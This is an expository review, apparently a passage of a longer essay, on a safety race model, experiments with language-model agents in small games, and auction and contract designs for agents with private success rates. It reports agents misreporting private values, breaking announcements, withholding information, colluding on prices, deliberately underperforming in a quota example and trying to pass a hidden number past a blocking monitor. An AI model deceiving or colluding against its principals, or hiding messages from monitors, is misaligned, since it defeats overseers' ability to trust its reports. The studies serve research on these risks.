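Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins the race. If the winner chose a safety level of *s*, its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

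Take two teams whose capabilities are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and suppose that each team considers a safe victory by its rival as bad as a disaster. The model then gives these results:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

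When the teams know nothing about their capabilities, luck has a large effect on who wins, so cutting precautions isn't worth the extra danger. When both capabilities are public, the weaker team has nothing to lose and drops all its precautions. The stronger team can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is almost none if the teams are evenly matched.

The size of the effect depends on the range of capabilities. If capabilities run from 0 to 1 instead, the risk is 50% when the teams know nothing and 67% when each team knows its own capability. The risk stays at 67% on average when the teams also know each other's capabilities.

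Information has the opposite effect in the bargaining example because A can use it to make an offer that B will accept. The teams in the race have no way to make a deal. If they could bind themselves to full precautions, the stronger team would still win without a disaster, but the weaker team would have no reason to agree unless it got a share of the prize. Without a way to enforce such an agreement, publishing the teams' capabilities would only help them decide how much safety to give up.

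## How language-model agents report and coordinate in experiments

Researchers have started to test whether language models misreport what they know when this benefits them. In most of the experiments, a few agents play a small game in which one has information that the others can't check, and the researchers compare what it tells them with the truth. The private information is usually an intention or a value, such as a price limit. It is not the agent's own capability in any of the experiments below, so they give only indirect evidence about how agents report their capabilities.

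### A drone that controls the map

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates two drones exploring a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator tells the first drone the values of four target cells. The first drone passes the values on to the second, which has no other source of information. The second drone picks a cell, and then the first picks one of the remaining three. Each drone has instructions to maximise the team's total score and, as a secondary goal, its own.

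In eight trials of four rounds each, the first drone misreported 72 of 128 values, or 56%. The rate was between 38% and 75% in every trial. Most often it reported a 2 as a 1, or a 1 as a 2. One round went like this:

| Cell | True value | Reported value | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | |
| (0,1) | −1 | −1 | |
| (0,2) | 1 | 2 | second drone |
| (1,2) | 2 | 0 | first drone |

The other three rounds of that trial ended the same way, so the first drone scored 8 points and the second scored 4. If the first drone had been honest, the second would presumably have taken the better cell each time.

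The false reports did not lower the team's score in this trial, although Huang and colleagues describe them as a trade-off between personal gain and collective performance. The team scored 12 points, the most it could have, because the total is the same whichever drone takes the 2. The first drone was also instructed to pursue its own score, and because the other drone chose before it, it could do so only by hiding the best cell. The experiment is good evidence that a model will lie when its stated goals reward lying, but only weak evidence that models lie against their instructions. All eight trials used the same incentives, so they don't show how many values a drone with nothing to gain would have got wrong.

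*Do Language Models Deceive?* (2026) reports that models deceived without being explicitly told to in 44% of competitive interactions in simulated art auctions. The private information was a bidder's interest in a work. The models labelled some of their own tactics, such as pretending not to be interested, as deceptive, so the figure depends partly on what each model counts as deception. Human bidders also commonly hide their interest from rivals.

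### Bargaining over a private price limit

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had pairs of agents bargain over groceries. The seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one. In each of up to six rounds, both named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint of their two prices once the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's, and both got nothing if they never agreed. The researchers ran 80 trials per model in each of four conditions: both agents knew the other's limit, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did.

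Game theory predicts that an agent that knows both limits will get most of the gain from trade. With all five models, it got less than half:

| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share | Seller's share when neither is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 56% |
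| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 60% |

According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the uninformed agent tended to open with an ambitious price and the informed one gave ground towards it.

The informed agents tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is a misleading but technically true statement, and 2 is withholding information without lying. The average ratings were between 1.0 and 1.3. In one negotiation, a seller who would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a fair price. People normally haggle this way too, but it didn't get the informed agents a better deal. Agents that the researchers trained to earn more from bargaining got better deals and became less honest. Training buyer and seller together favoured sellers and reduced the total gain from trade.

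At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition, even when neither agent knew the other's limit. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so trade was always worthwhile and a price of $2.10 would always have suited both. The result therefore doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which applies when it is uncertain whether trade is worthwhile.

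Huang and colleagues got a different result in a similar experiment with three runs per condition. In the first version, the supplier's cost was $40 and the purchaser's limit was $120. In the second, they were $70 and $150. A supplier that knew the purchaser's limit took 56% of the gain in the first version and 68% in the second. In the second version, the two almost never reached a deal when the supplier knew only that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier.

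The prompts may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues also told their best-informed supplier that its customer was desperate. In the rice example, Miceli-Barone and colleagues told the seller to seek competitive prices and a modest profit. A seller with those instructions might settle for less, however much information it had about the buyer.

### Announcing one move and making another

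In other experiments, the private fact is what an agent intends to do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. Each prompt gave the payoffs, the move the model had "publicly announced" and the moves the other players had announced. In one game, a player who volunteers gets $0. A player who doesn't volunteer gets $1 if someone else does, and loses $5 if nobody does.

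The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases on average, from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

However, Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models, using every possible combination so that all models faced the same choices. A model that ignored its assigned announcement would depart from it half the time in the three games with two moves and five times in six in the three games with six moves. The average is 67%, almost exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. The figures may therefore show only that models give little weight to a promise that someone else made for them.

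The models' explanations support this reading. GPT-5.1 graded 20,428 of them, and for most models, most explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. When players could gain by changing their move, they did so 73% of the time if it wouldn't hurt the group and 38% of the time if it would. A player could gain without hurting the group, for instance, by not volunteering when everyone else had announced that they would.

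Models that choose their own announcements can break them more deliberately. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three models play six games for ten rounds, writing a private plan before each announcement and move. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned to break over 90% of the announcements they broke. For GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick, the figure was at least 96% in two games, one about splitting a restaurant bill and one about going to a bar that may be crowded.

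The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and act against nearly all its announcements in another, so a single rate of dishonesty is a poor summary of a model's behavior. The instruction to write a plan may also have made the models more deliberate.

### Withholding help for no gain

An agent may also withhold useful information when it gains nothing by doing so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents, all copies of one model, tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. The contents of each piece were private, but a public directory showed which agent held it. An agent that sent a piece still had it afterwards, and neither gained nor lost anything by sending it. All the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue.

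A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, five times. They then automated one side of the exchange. In one version, software sent all the requests and the model decided whether to answer them. In the other, software answered all the requests and the model had to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. The table gives results for six of the models as a percentage of the program's score:

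| Model | Normal | Software asks, model answers | Model asks, software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did nearly as well as the program when it only had to ask for information, but very badly when it had to provide information. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did poorly mainly because they failed to cooperate, while GPT-4.1-mini also lacked the skill to do the tasks. They report that, in their private notes, agents in the weaker groups often gave strategic reasons for withholding information.

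The result for o3-mini is hard to explain by unwillingness to share alone. It answered 95% of requests in normal runs, and its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests automatically. Automatic requests should have helped if the model was equally willing to share in both cases. The number of requests may have confused it, or it may have responded differently to requests from software.

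A bonus of 10% of a task's revenue for sharing information improved the results of models that had withheld it. Explicit instructions on when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that struggled with the tasks themselves.

These failures also weaken the unravelling argument, because A can't conclude much from B's silence if B sometimes withholds information for no reason.

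### Collusion

Agents collude when they coordinate on reports or actions that benefit them at the principal's expense. For example, A and B could collude on their reports to the principal by both quoting a high price for an easy repair, both doing badly in a trial to keep their quotas low, or giving each other's work high marks.

Huang and colleagues tested whether three sellers would collude on prices. Each seller could supply the same product at a cost of $10. In each of ten rounds, the sellers posted prices and sent each other messages. The lowest price won the sale, and sellers who tied for the lowest price split the profit. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed high, at $15 or more. The prompts didn't mention collusion.

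One of five runs was collusive with the basic prompt, compared with none of five when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns and three of five when it also gave them a patient, long-term personality. With only five runs per prompt, these differences could be due to chance. In one run, all three sellers charged $15 from the first round and encouraged each other to avoid price wars.

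**Repetition.** In a single round, collusion at $15 isn't stable. Each seller earns a third of $5, or $1.67, but a seller that charges $14 wins the whole sale and earns $4. Repeated play can change this, because the others can punish a seller that undercuts them. Suppose they respond by charging $10 from then on, which leaves no profit for anyone. If *n* sellers collude and each values a dollar in the next round at *δ* dollars now, undercutting doesn't pay as long as

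(5/*n*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 4, or *δ* ≥ 1 − 5/(4*n*).

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers because each seller's share of the collusive profit is smaller. The minimum *δ* rises from 0.58 with three sellers to 0.875 with ten.

Changing the group between rounds also weakens the threat of punishment. If *δ* is 0.9 but the three sellers have a 60% chance of meeting again in the next round, future punishment carries a weight of only 0.54, which is too little to deter undercutting. Punishment also fails if sellers can't tell who broke the agreement.

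The three sellers that charged $15 in the first round were still charging it in the tenth, and congratulating each other on their cooperation. If they knew the game was about to end, they weren't maximising their profits. No one can punish a seller after the last round, so each seller gains by undercutting the others then. Since they will all undercut in the last round anyway, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. By this reasoning, sellers who know which round is last should undercut each other in every round. These sellers may have been continuing a friendly conversation instead of carrying out a strategy.

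Collusion can also break down when agents have to pay to help each other. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents shared a processor with 20 cheap hours, and each needed ten. An agent that finished a stage of its work could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent moved the third ahead of the second, sometimes explaining that it wanted an ally. When moving another agent was free, the first and third tended to take turns until the cheap hours were gone, leaving the second unable to finish. When it cost $80, they stopped after each had helped the other once.

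**Similar models.** Copies of a model could collude without an agreement if their choices are similar enough. In the earlier quota example, an agent that takes the other's choice as fixed always does its best. But suppose two copies make the same choice with probability *r*, and each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. An agent that holds back then earns $30 with probability *r* and nothing otherwise, an average of $30*r*. An agent that does its best earns $6 with probability *r* and $36 otherwise, an average of $(36 − 30*r*). Both therefore hold back if *r* is above 0.6. Models from different developers might also make similar choices if they learned from similar text.

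Some evidence suggests that agents find it harder to coordinate when they run on different models. In the mixed groups in *When Agents Lie*, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. This led to payoff gaps of up to 5 points that lasted all ten rounds. Mixing models to prevent collusion might therefore let some agents exploit others.

Running on the same model is not enough for agents to coordinate, as Yadav and colleagues found with ten copies of one model. Agents can also fail to show restraint when it would benefit them all. Huang and colleagues had five agents share 20 units of computing power and cut everyone's allocation steeply if the requests exceeded that total. Each agent got 4 units if all five asked for 4, but only 2 if all five asked for 8. The agents asked for too much on average, even when their instructions put staying within the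 limit first. Agents that ask for too much in this setting would probably have trouble sustaining collusion that depends on restraint.

**Hidden messages.** Colluding agents may also need to communicate without the principal noticing. Huang and colleagues tested this in ten runs in which one GPT-4o-mini agent tried to send another a secret number while a third blocked any message containing numerical information. The receiver never worked out the number. But GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models, and the agents had no chance to agree on a code beforehand.

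### What small games can show

Several of these experiments gave the models a reason to deceive or a role to play. In the map game, the first drone was told to care about its own score, and Shi and colleagues told models to make "a strategic decision to maximize your outcome". Operators may give deployed agents similar instructions, so the results are still relevant to those agents. But the results show how models respond to such instructions, and the two bargaining experiments suggest that a different prompt can produce different behaviour.

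The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, argues that experiments with simple games can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. Simple games leave out much of what matters in practice, and complex games make it hard to separate a model's willingness to cooperate from its general reasoning ability. Models have also probably read about the classic games during training. They may recognise a game as a test and change their behaviour, especially if the game looks nothing like their usual work.

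Tilli also points out that current agents are not very good at pursuing goals, so they may appear to cooperate only because they fail to notice a chance to gain. Huang and colleagues provide a possible example from a simulated warehouse, where a packing agent lost points while waiting for a slower agent to fetch items. Gemini 2.5 Flash took over the other agent's job in nine of ten runs, and GPT-4o-mini never did. GPT-4o-mini may have stuck to its role because it gave more weight to the rules, or because it failed to work out how to stop losing points. If it failed to work this out, a more capable successor might behave differently.

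The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying one property of an agent at a time across many tasks, such as whether it keeps commitments even when doing so is against its interests, or whether it can assess its own capabilities. Researchers could then use games to check whether these properties predict how groups of agents behave. This would make it easier to tell whether a result reflects the agent or the wording of one game. But researchers could miss important properties or define them badly.

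The experiments are also a limited guide to private capability because the agents were told their private information. The drone was given the true cell values and the bargainers their exact price limits, so the researchers could compare each agent's statements with what it had been told. An agent asked for its chance of repairing a fault has no such number to look up, and the models tested earlier were often wrong about their chances by 30 percentage points or more. If researchers repeated the map game with success rates instead of cell values, many false reports would be honest mistakes. To identify the lies, they would also have to vary what the drone gains from a false report.

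## Auctions and contracts for agents with private success rates

A planner that hires agents from outside firms can ask each of them for a price. If every agent is certain to finish the job, a standard auction gives them a reason to ask for their true cost. Agents that might fail also have to tell the planner how likely they are to succeed, and the same auction gives them a reason to exaggerate their chances. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) solves this problem for a single job by making payment depend on the result.

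### The second-price auction

Suppose a repair is worth 10 to the planner. Agent A could do it at a cost of 1 and agent B at a cost of 3, and we assume for now that both are certain to succeed. The planner doesn't know these costs. If it hired the lowest bidder at that bidder's asking price, A would try to guess B's bid and ask for slightly less.

In a *second-price* or Vickrey auction, the lowest bidder gets the job but receives the second-lowest bid. If both agents bid their costs, A wins and receives 3. A's own bid affects whether it wins, but not how much it receives. If A bid above 3, it would lose the job and its profit of 2. If a third agent bid 0.50, A could win only by bidding less, and it would then lose 0.50 on the job. Bidding its true cost is therefore A's best choice whatever the others do, so the auction passes Hurwicz's stricter test of honesty.

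The planner also needs a *reserve price*, the most it will pay. Porter and colleagues start from a version in which this is the full value of the job, so A would receive 10 if B didn't bid. A could therefore pay B not to bid, which is one of the forms of collusion that auctions are vulnerable to.

### When the winner may fail

Now suppose A succeeds 50% of the time and B 80%, and each agent pays its cost whether or not it succeeds. A's expected surplus (the expected value of its work minus its cost) is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and B's is 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. The planner should choose B, but an auction based only on costs selects A.

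The planner could also ask for success rates and hire the agent with the highest reported surplus. To extend the second-price auction to this case, it would pay the winner the value of its work minus the highest surplus that any other agent offers. But the planner would calculate the value of A's work from A's own claim. If A claimed that it always succeeded, its reported surplus would be 9, and it would win and receive 10 − 5 = 5. It would make a profit of 4 although it fails half the time. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example with three graphics contractors, in which the least reliable one gains by claiming certain success.

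A fixed payment for success doesn't make agents honest either. Porter and colleagues consider agents with no costs. If the planner hires the agent that claims the highest success rate and pays it only when it succeeds, every agent will claim 100%, because an agent loses nothing by trying and failing.

### Paying for success

Porter and colleagues keep the extended auction but base the payment on whether the winner actually succeeds instead of on its stated success rate. The job still goes to the agent with the highest reported surplus. If the job is worth *V* and the best other agent reports a surplus of *H*, the winner receives *V* − *H* if it succeeds and pays a fine of *H* if it fails. If no other agent offers a positive surplus, *H* is zero.

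With A and B, the rule gives these results:

| | Winner receives on success | Winner receives on failure | Average payment | Winner's cost | Winner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents are honest, so B wins | 6 | −4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A claims it always succeeds, so A wins | 5 | −5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the winner's true success rate is *p* and its true cost is *c*, its expected profit is

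*pV* − *c* − *H*,

which is its true surplus minus the best surplus on offer elsewhere. An agent therefore wants to win only if its true surplus is above *H*, and an honest report makes it win in exactly those cases. The argument is the same as for the second-price auction, with surplus in place of cost.

The planner takes no risk under this rule. When B wins, the planner gets 10 − 6 = 4 if the repair works and collects a fine of 4 if it doesn't. B gets 10 more for succeeding than for failing, the full value of the repair, so it also has good reason to work hard. Porter and colleagues note that many of their results still hold if agents can fail on purpose.

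The planner learns from the auction which agent offers the largest surplus, but not how likely that agent is to succeed. B could report a success rate of 90% and a cost of 4 without changing the outcome, because its reported surplus would still be 5. The planner therefore can't rely on the reported success rates for other decisions, such as how closely to supervise B.

The fines are the main practical difficulty. When B fails, it pays a fine of 4 on top of the 3 it has already spent, so it loses 7. A small supplier may be unable or unwilling to take that risk. Porter and colleagues say they don't know how to reduce this risk. The planner could pay every agent enough in advance to cover its possible losses, but this would make the auction far too expensive.

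### Jobs that depend on each other

A planner with several independent jobs can hold a separate auction for each, but some jobs are worth something only together. In an example from Porter and colleagues, two tasks are worth 3 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. Agent A can do only the first and agent B only the second, both at no cost and with no risk of failure. If either agent were missing, the planner would get nothing, so the rule gives each of them the full 3, and the planner pays 6 in total for a result worth 3.

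A different payment rule wouldn't help. Suppose the two tasks are worth 3 together and each agent's cost is either 0 or 2. If one agent's cost is 2 and the other's is 0, the tasks are worth doing, so the planner must pay the agent with the higher cost at least 2. An agent whose cost is 0 could claim that its cost is 2, so the planner must pay it at least 2 as well. When both costs are 0, the planner therefore pays at least 4 for tasks worth 3. Porter and colleagues use this argument to prove that no mechanism can meet four conditions at once when tasks are worth more together than separately: it always picks the best assignment, honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others report, no honest agent expects to lose by taking part, and the planner doesn't expect to lose either.

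The order of tasks can cause further problems. If B can test a patch only after A has written one that works, B's profit depends on A's true success rate. A false report from A may then give B a reason to lie too. Porter and colleagues modify the mechanism for such jobs so that honesty is best for each agent as long as the others are honest.

Both problems become easier if the planner can check costs after the work. It can then refund each agent's actual cost and add a share of the total surplus. Every agent then wants the planner to choose the best assignment, and the planner can keep nearly all of the surplus by making the shares small. For AI agents, a record of computing costs might make this check possible, provided that suppliers couldn't inflate it.

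### Agents that misjudge their chances

Payment for success gives agents a reason to report what they believe, but their beliefs may be wrong. Suppose A thinks it succeeds 70% of the time, but its true rate is 50%. It reports a surplus of 6, beats B, and loses 1 on average. The expected surplus from the repair falls from 5 to 4 because A does it instead of B. The planner still gains, because it receives B's reported surplus of 5 whether or not the repair succeeds, compared with 4 when both agents know their chances.

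Underconfidence hurts the planner. If B put its chance of success at 65%, it would report a surplus of 3.5. A would win, and the planner would get only 3.5.

An auction tends to select overconfident agents until they run out of money, because the highest report among many often comes from an agent that has overestimated itself. Ramchurn and colleagues criticise the earlier mechanism for relying on agents to measure their own success rates accurately. They add that an agent and its customer may disagree about whether a job succeeded. In their example, a contractor sincerely reports a high success rate because it thinks its images are good enough for a feature film, but the film company disagrees.

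### What self-knowledge could be worth

*MarketBench*, the April 2026 study of agents that bid for software tasks, includes a simple model of what a planner could gain if agents knew their own abilities. In the model, each agent inspects the task, learns with certainty whether it can do it, and bids only if it can. The planner hires the cheaper of those that bid.

A and B fit this model if A can do half of all tasks and B can do 80%, independently of each other. The planner's options then compare as follows:

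| Method | Chance of a working repair | Average cost | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 50% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Always use B | 80% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Use both at once | 90% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Try A, then B if A fails | 90% | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Market in which agents know what they can do | 90% | 1.7 | 7.3 |

In the market, A does the task half the time, for a surplus of 9. B does it in the 40% of cases where A can't and B can, for a surplus of 7. In the other 10%, nobody bids and the planner spends nothing. The average surplus is 0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.3.

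*MarketBench* doesn't include the fourth method in its comparison. If the planner can check a repair, it can try the cheap agent first, without asking either agent anything. This achieves most of the market's gain over always using B. Self-knowledge adds only the remaining 0.8 by avoiding attempts that were bound to fail, though avoiding them would also save time.

The 7.3 is also the combined gain of the planner and the agents. The model has agents bid just enough to cover their costs. In a second-price auction with a reserve price of 10, an agent that knew it could do the task would receive 10 whenever the other couldn't. The planner would gain only when both could do the task, which happens 40% of the time. It would then pay A 3, so its average gain would be 2.8 and the agents would keep the other 4.5. A planner that knew the agents' costs could keep the full 7.3 by offering A a payment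 of 1 for success and, if A declined, offering B a payment of 3.

### How models bid

The researchers then tested whether current models can predict their own performance accurately enough to bid well. They asked six models to estimate their chances of fixing each of 93 software bugs in one attempt and how many tokens they would process, then compared these estimates with the results of separate runs.

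The models' actual success rates were all between 75% and 81%, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. Only the two Claude models' estimates had better Brier scores than a constant estimate based on the average success rate. All six models underestimated how many tokens they would use. Gemini 3 Pro Preview expected to use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

The researchers turned these estimates into bids in a simulated auction. Each auction had one bidder and a random reserve price between $0 and $1. If the model's bid was below the reserve price, it got the job at that price. It received the money only if it succeeded, and failure carried a $2 penalty. A bid that just breaks even is

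(token cost + 2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*,

where *p* is the model's estimate of its chance of success.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 28% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 77% | 29% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93% | 81% | 85% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
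| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 5% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66% | 80% | 5% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 75% | 22% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The last column shows what each model would have earned if it had accepted only the tasks it could do. Five of the six models earned less than a third of that amount.

The size of the penalty explains much of the pattern. A model that estimates its chance of success at below two thirds has to bid more than $1 to break even, so it can't win. GPT-5.2's average estimate was 63%, and it turned down almost every task, including many it could do. With a smaller penalty, its underconfidence would have cost it less.

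Gemini's high profit is harder to explain. The model failed on 19% of the tasks and won 85% of its auctions. If it won about equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do, it would pay about 33 cents per task in penalties and could receive no more than 40 cents on average. The published profit of 30 cents may therefore leave out some of the penalties.

The GPT models' underconfidence also contrasts with the large overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found on harder software tasks. One possible reason is that the request for an estimate didn't describe the tools the models would have. When their actual success rates were measured, the models could run tests and revise their work. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 37 (74%) with these tools and 24 (48%) with a simpler set-up that allowed only two attempts at writing a patch and no test runs. Its average estimate of 63% lies between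 these two rates.

Each auction had only one bidder, so the simulation tests whether a model takes on profitable work, not whether an auction would pick the best of several agents.

### Showing models their record

The researchers also tried giving each model a summary of its results on the other tasks. For one task, for example, they told Claude Opus 4.5 that it had solved 81.5% of the others, that its average estimated chance of success on them was 76.6%, and that it typically used 2.4 times as many tokens as it expected. If at least five of the other tasks came from the same software project, the summary included the model's record on those separately.

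This corrected most of the average bias. The six models' average estimate rose from 73% to 81%, close to their actual success rate of 79%, and their calibration error fell from about 11% to 6%. But their Brier scores were still slightly worse than a constant estimate's. Average profit barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, and the gap to the full-information profit shrank only from 24 cents to 23. The models now estimated their overall success rates better, but they still couldn't predict well enough which tasks they would fail.

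In a further experiment, six models competed for 50 tasks. Each model stated a price and its chance of success, and a scoring rule picked the winner. If the winner failed, a different model got a second attempt. This market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 when GPT-5.2 made both attempts. A repeat of the same market solved only 23, partly because Gemini's confident bids won it tasks that it then failed. When a single model assigned the tasks, 27 were solved, and a market whose bidders had seen their own records solved 28. Since two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, the experiment can't show which method is best. The researchers think the first market's advantage came mainly from using several different models.

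### When the judge makes mistakes

Paying for success also requires determining whether the agent succeeded. Software tests can do this for some repairs, but many answers have no such test. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which the judge makes mistakes. The auctions are used for *routing*, which means choosing a model for each question to balance quality and cost. Most routers predict how well each model will do, but in this auction the models' providers make the predictions and submit bids.

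The rule is the same as in Porter and colleagues, except that payment depends on whether an automatic evaluator accepts the winner's answer. The winner receives *V* − *H* if the evaluator accepts it and −*H* if it doesn't. A provider's profit therefore depends on its chance of being accepted instead of its chance of being right, and its best bid is *V* times its estimated chance of acceptance, minus its cost.

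Suppose the evaluator accepts 70% of A's repairs, although only 50% of them work, and accepts 80% of B's, all of which work. Neither agent misreports under the auction's rules. A reports a surplus of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 and beats B's 5. A receives an average of 0.7 × 10 − 5 = 2 and makes a profit of 1. The planner pays 2 for a repair worth 5 on average, so it gains 3. With an accurate evaluator, B would have won and the planner would have gained 4.

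Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss of surplus is at most

2*VL*(*M*<sub>post</sub> + *M*<sub>ante</sub>),

where *M*<sub>post</sub> measures the evaluator's error, *M*<sub>ante</sub> is the largest error in any provider's prediction of the evaluator's verdict, and *L* is the most that the chance of success can change with a small change in how well the model suits the task. The loss therefore disappears as the errors do. However, their model assumes that the evaluator's errors follow the same pattern for every provider. It doesn't cover the example above, in which A's faulty repairs are more convincing than B's.

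The proof that honest bidding is best also assumes that a provider learns nothing about its own chances from other providers' bids. In practice, a low bid from B could mean that the question is hard. Chen and colleagues show that if B's bid would change A's estimate of its own chances by at most *δ*, A can gain at most *Vδ* by misreporting on a job worth *V*. For a job worth 10 and a *δ* of 0.05, that is at most 0.5.

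They tested the auction on existing records of 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answering questions from six benchmarks. On all six, the auction had higher answer quality than five existing routers, averaged over a range of costs. Its lead over the best router was about three percentage points on one programming benchmark and less than a tenth of a point on a test of everyday reasoning.

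In this experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network for each language model to predict, from the model's past results, which questions it would answer correctly. The language models did not make their own bids, and the bidders followed the recommended strategy instead of looking for ways to profit from misreporting. The experiment supports using past results to predict success.

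### Contracts without fines

Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, study a planner that cannot fine agents for failing. Each agent's cost and success rate are private, and the planner can't see whether the agent makes an effort. An agent that makes no effort has no cost and always fails. The planner can only offer a payment for success, and it aims to maximize its own profit rather than total surplus.

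If the payment for success is *α*, an agent with success rate *p* and cost *c* will make an effort only if *pα* is at least *c*, which means *α* must be at least *c*/*p*. This ratio determines how an agent compares offers. An agent with a cost of 1 and a success rate of 20% has the same ratio as one with a cost of 4 and a success rate of 80%, so both rank any set of offers in the same order. Bollini and colleagues prove that, in any incentive-compatible mechanism for one task, lowering an agent's ratio never reduces its chance of getting the job.

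This can force the planner to accept worse agents. Suppose the repair is still worth 10 and the planner already knows B's cost and success rate, but A is equally likely to be strong or weak:

| | Success rate | Cost | Lowest payment for which it will work | Planner's expected profit at that payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if strong | 90% | 1.8 | 2.00 | 7.2 |
| A, if weak | 30% | 0.3 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
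| B | 80% | 3.0 | 3.75 | 5.0 |

The planner would like to hire A if it is strong and B otherwise, for an average profit of 6.1. But a weak A would accept any offer that a strong A accepts. If the planner offered a payment of 2 to A for a successful repair, its average profit would be 7.2 from a strong A and 2.4 from a weak one, or 4.8 overall. The planner does better by always hiring B, for a profit of 5.

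A fine would solve this problem. The planner could offer A the full 10 for success but charge it slightly less than 7.2 to take the job. If A is strong, it would accept, because its expected payment of 9 would cover the charge and its cost. If A is weak, it would decline, because it could expect only 3. The planner would then get almost the full 6.1. The ban on fines protects agents from large losses, but here it also stops the planner from distinguishing a strong agent from a weak one.

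For one task, Bollini and colleagues find a simple mechanism that maximizes the planner's profit. The planner gives each possible type a score, which reflects the profit from hiring it and the extra payments needed to keep other types honest. It hires the agent with the highest score, or nobody if no score is positive. The planner never needs to choose at random between agents with different scores, and it can earn just as much with a version in which honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others report. With *N* agents and *K* possible types for each, the planner gets at least 1/(*NK*) of the profit it could make if it knew everyone's type. With two agents of two types each, this guarantees only a quarter, and Bollini and colleagues show that no mechanism can guarantee much more.

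With two tasks, there may be no best mechanism. Bollini and colleagues construct an example with two agents, each with two possible types, in which the planner can raise its profit by making some assignments rarer and increasing the payment for success when they occur. An agent might have a 10% chance of getting a task that pays 50, or a 1% chance of getting one that pays 500. Both offers have the same expected payment if the agent always succeeds, so the rarer one can still keep the agent honest, but the planner uses a costly assignment less often. The planner can always make the assignment rarer, so its profit can approach an upper limit but never reach it. For a fixed number of agents, a computer can efficiently find a mechanism that comes as close to this limit as the planner wants. But that mechanism might depend on enormous payments that almost never occur, which real suppliers probably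 wouldn't trust.

### Skills described in words

All these mechanisms require agents to report numbers, but agents usually describe their skills in words. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matches agents to tasks partly by skill labels such as "Data Classification". A program on a blockchain checks that an agent has listed every skill the task requires. This check can't confirm that the agent has those skills, so the system also relies on a reputation score that it updates after each job.

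Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, considers agents that submit free text describing their skills, a plan and a forecast of how the plan will go. A language model could read these proposals, choose an agent, judge the finished work and set the payment. But a persuasive proposal might then influence the verdict on the work as well as the choice of agent. Della Penna suggests that the planner can use everything in an agent's proposal to decide whether to hire it, but that the verdict that determines the agent's payment should come from other evidence, such as hidden tests or a later audit.

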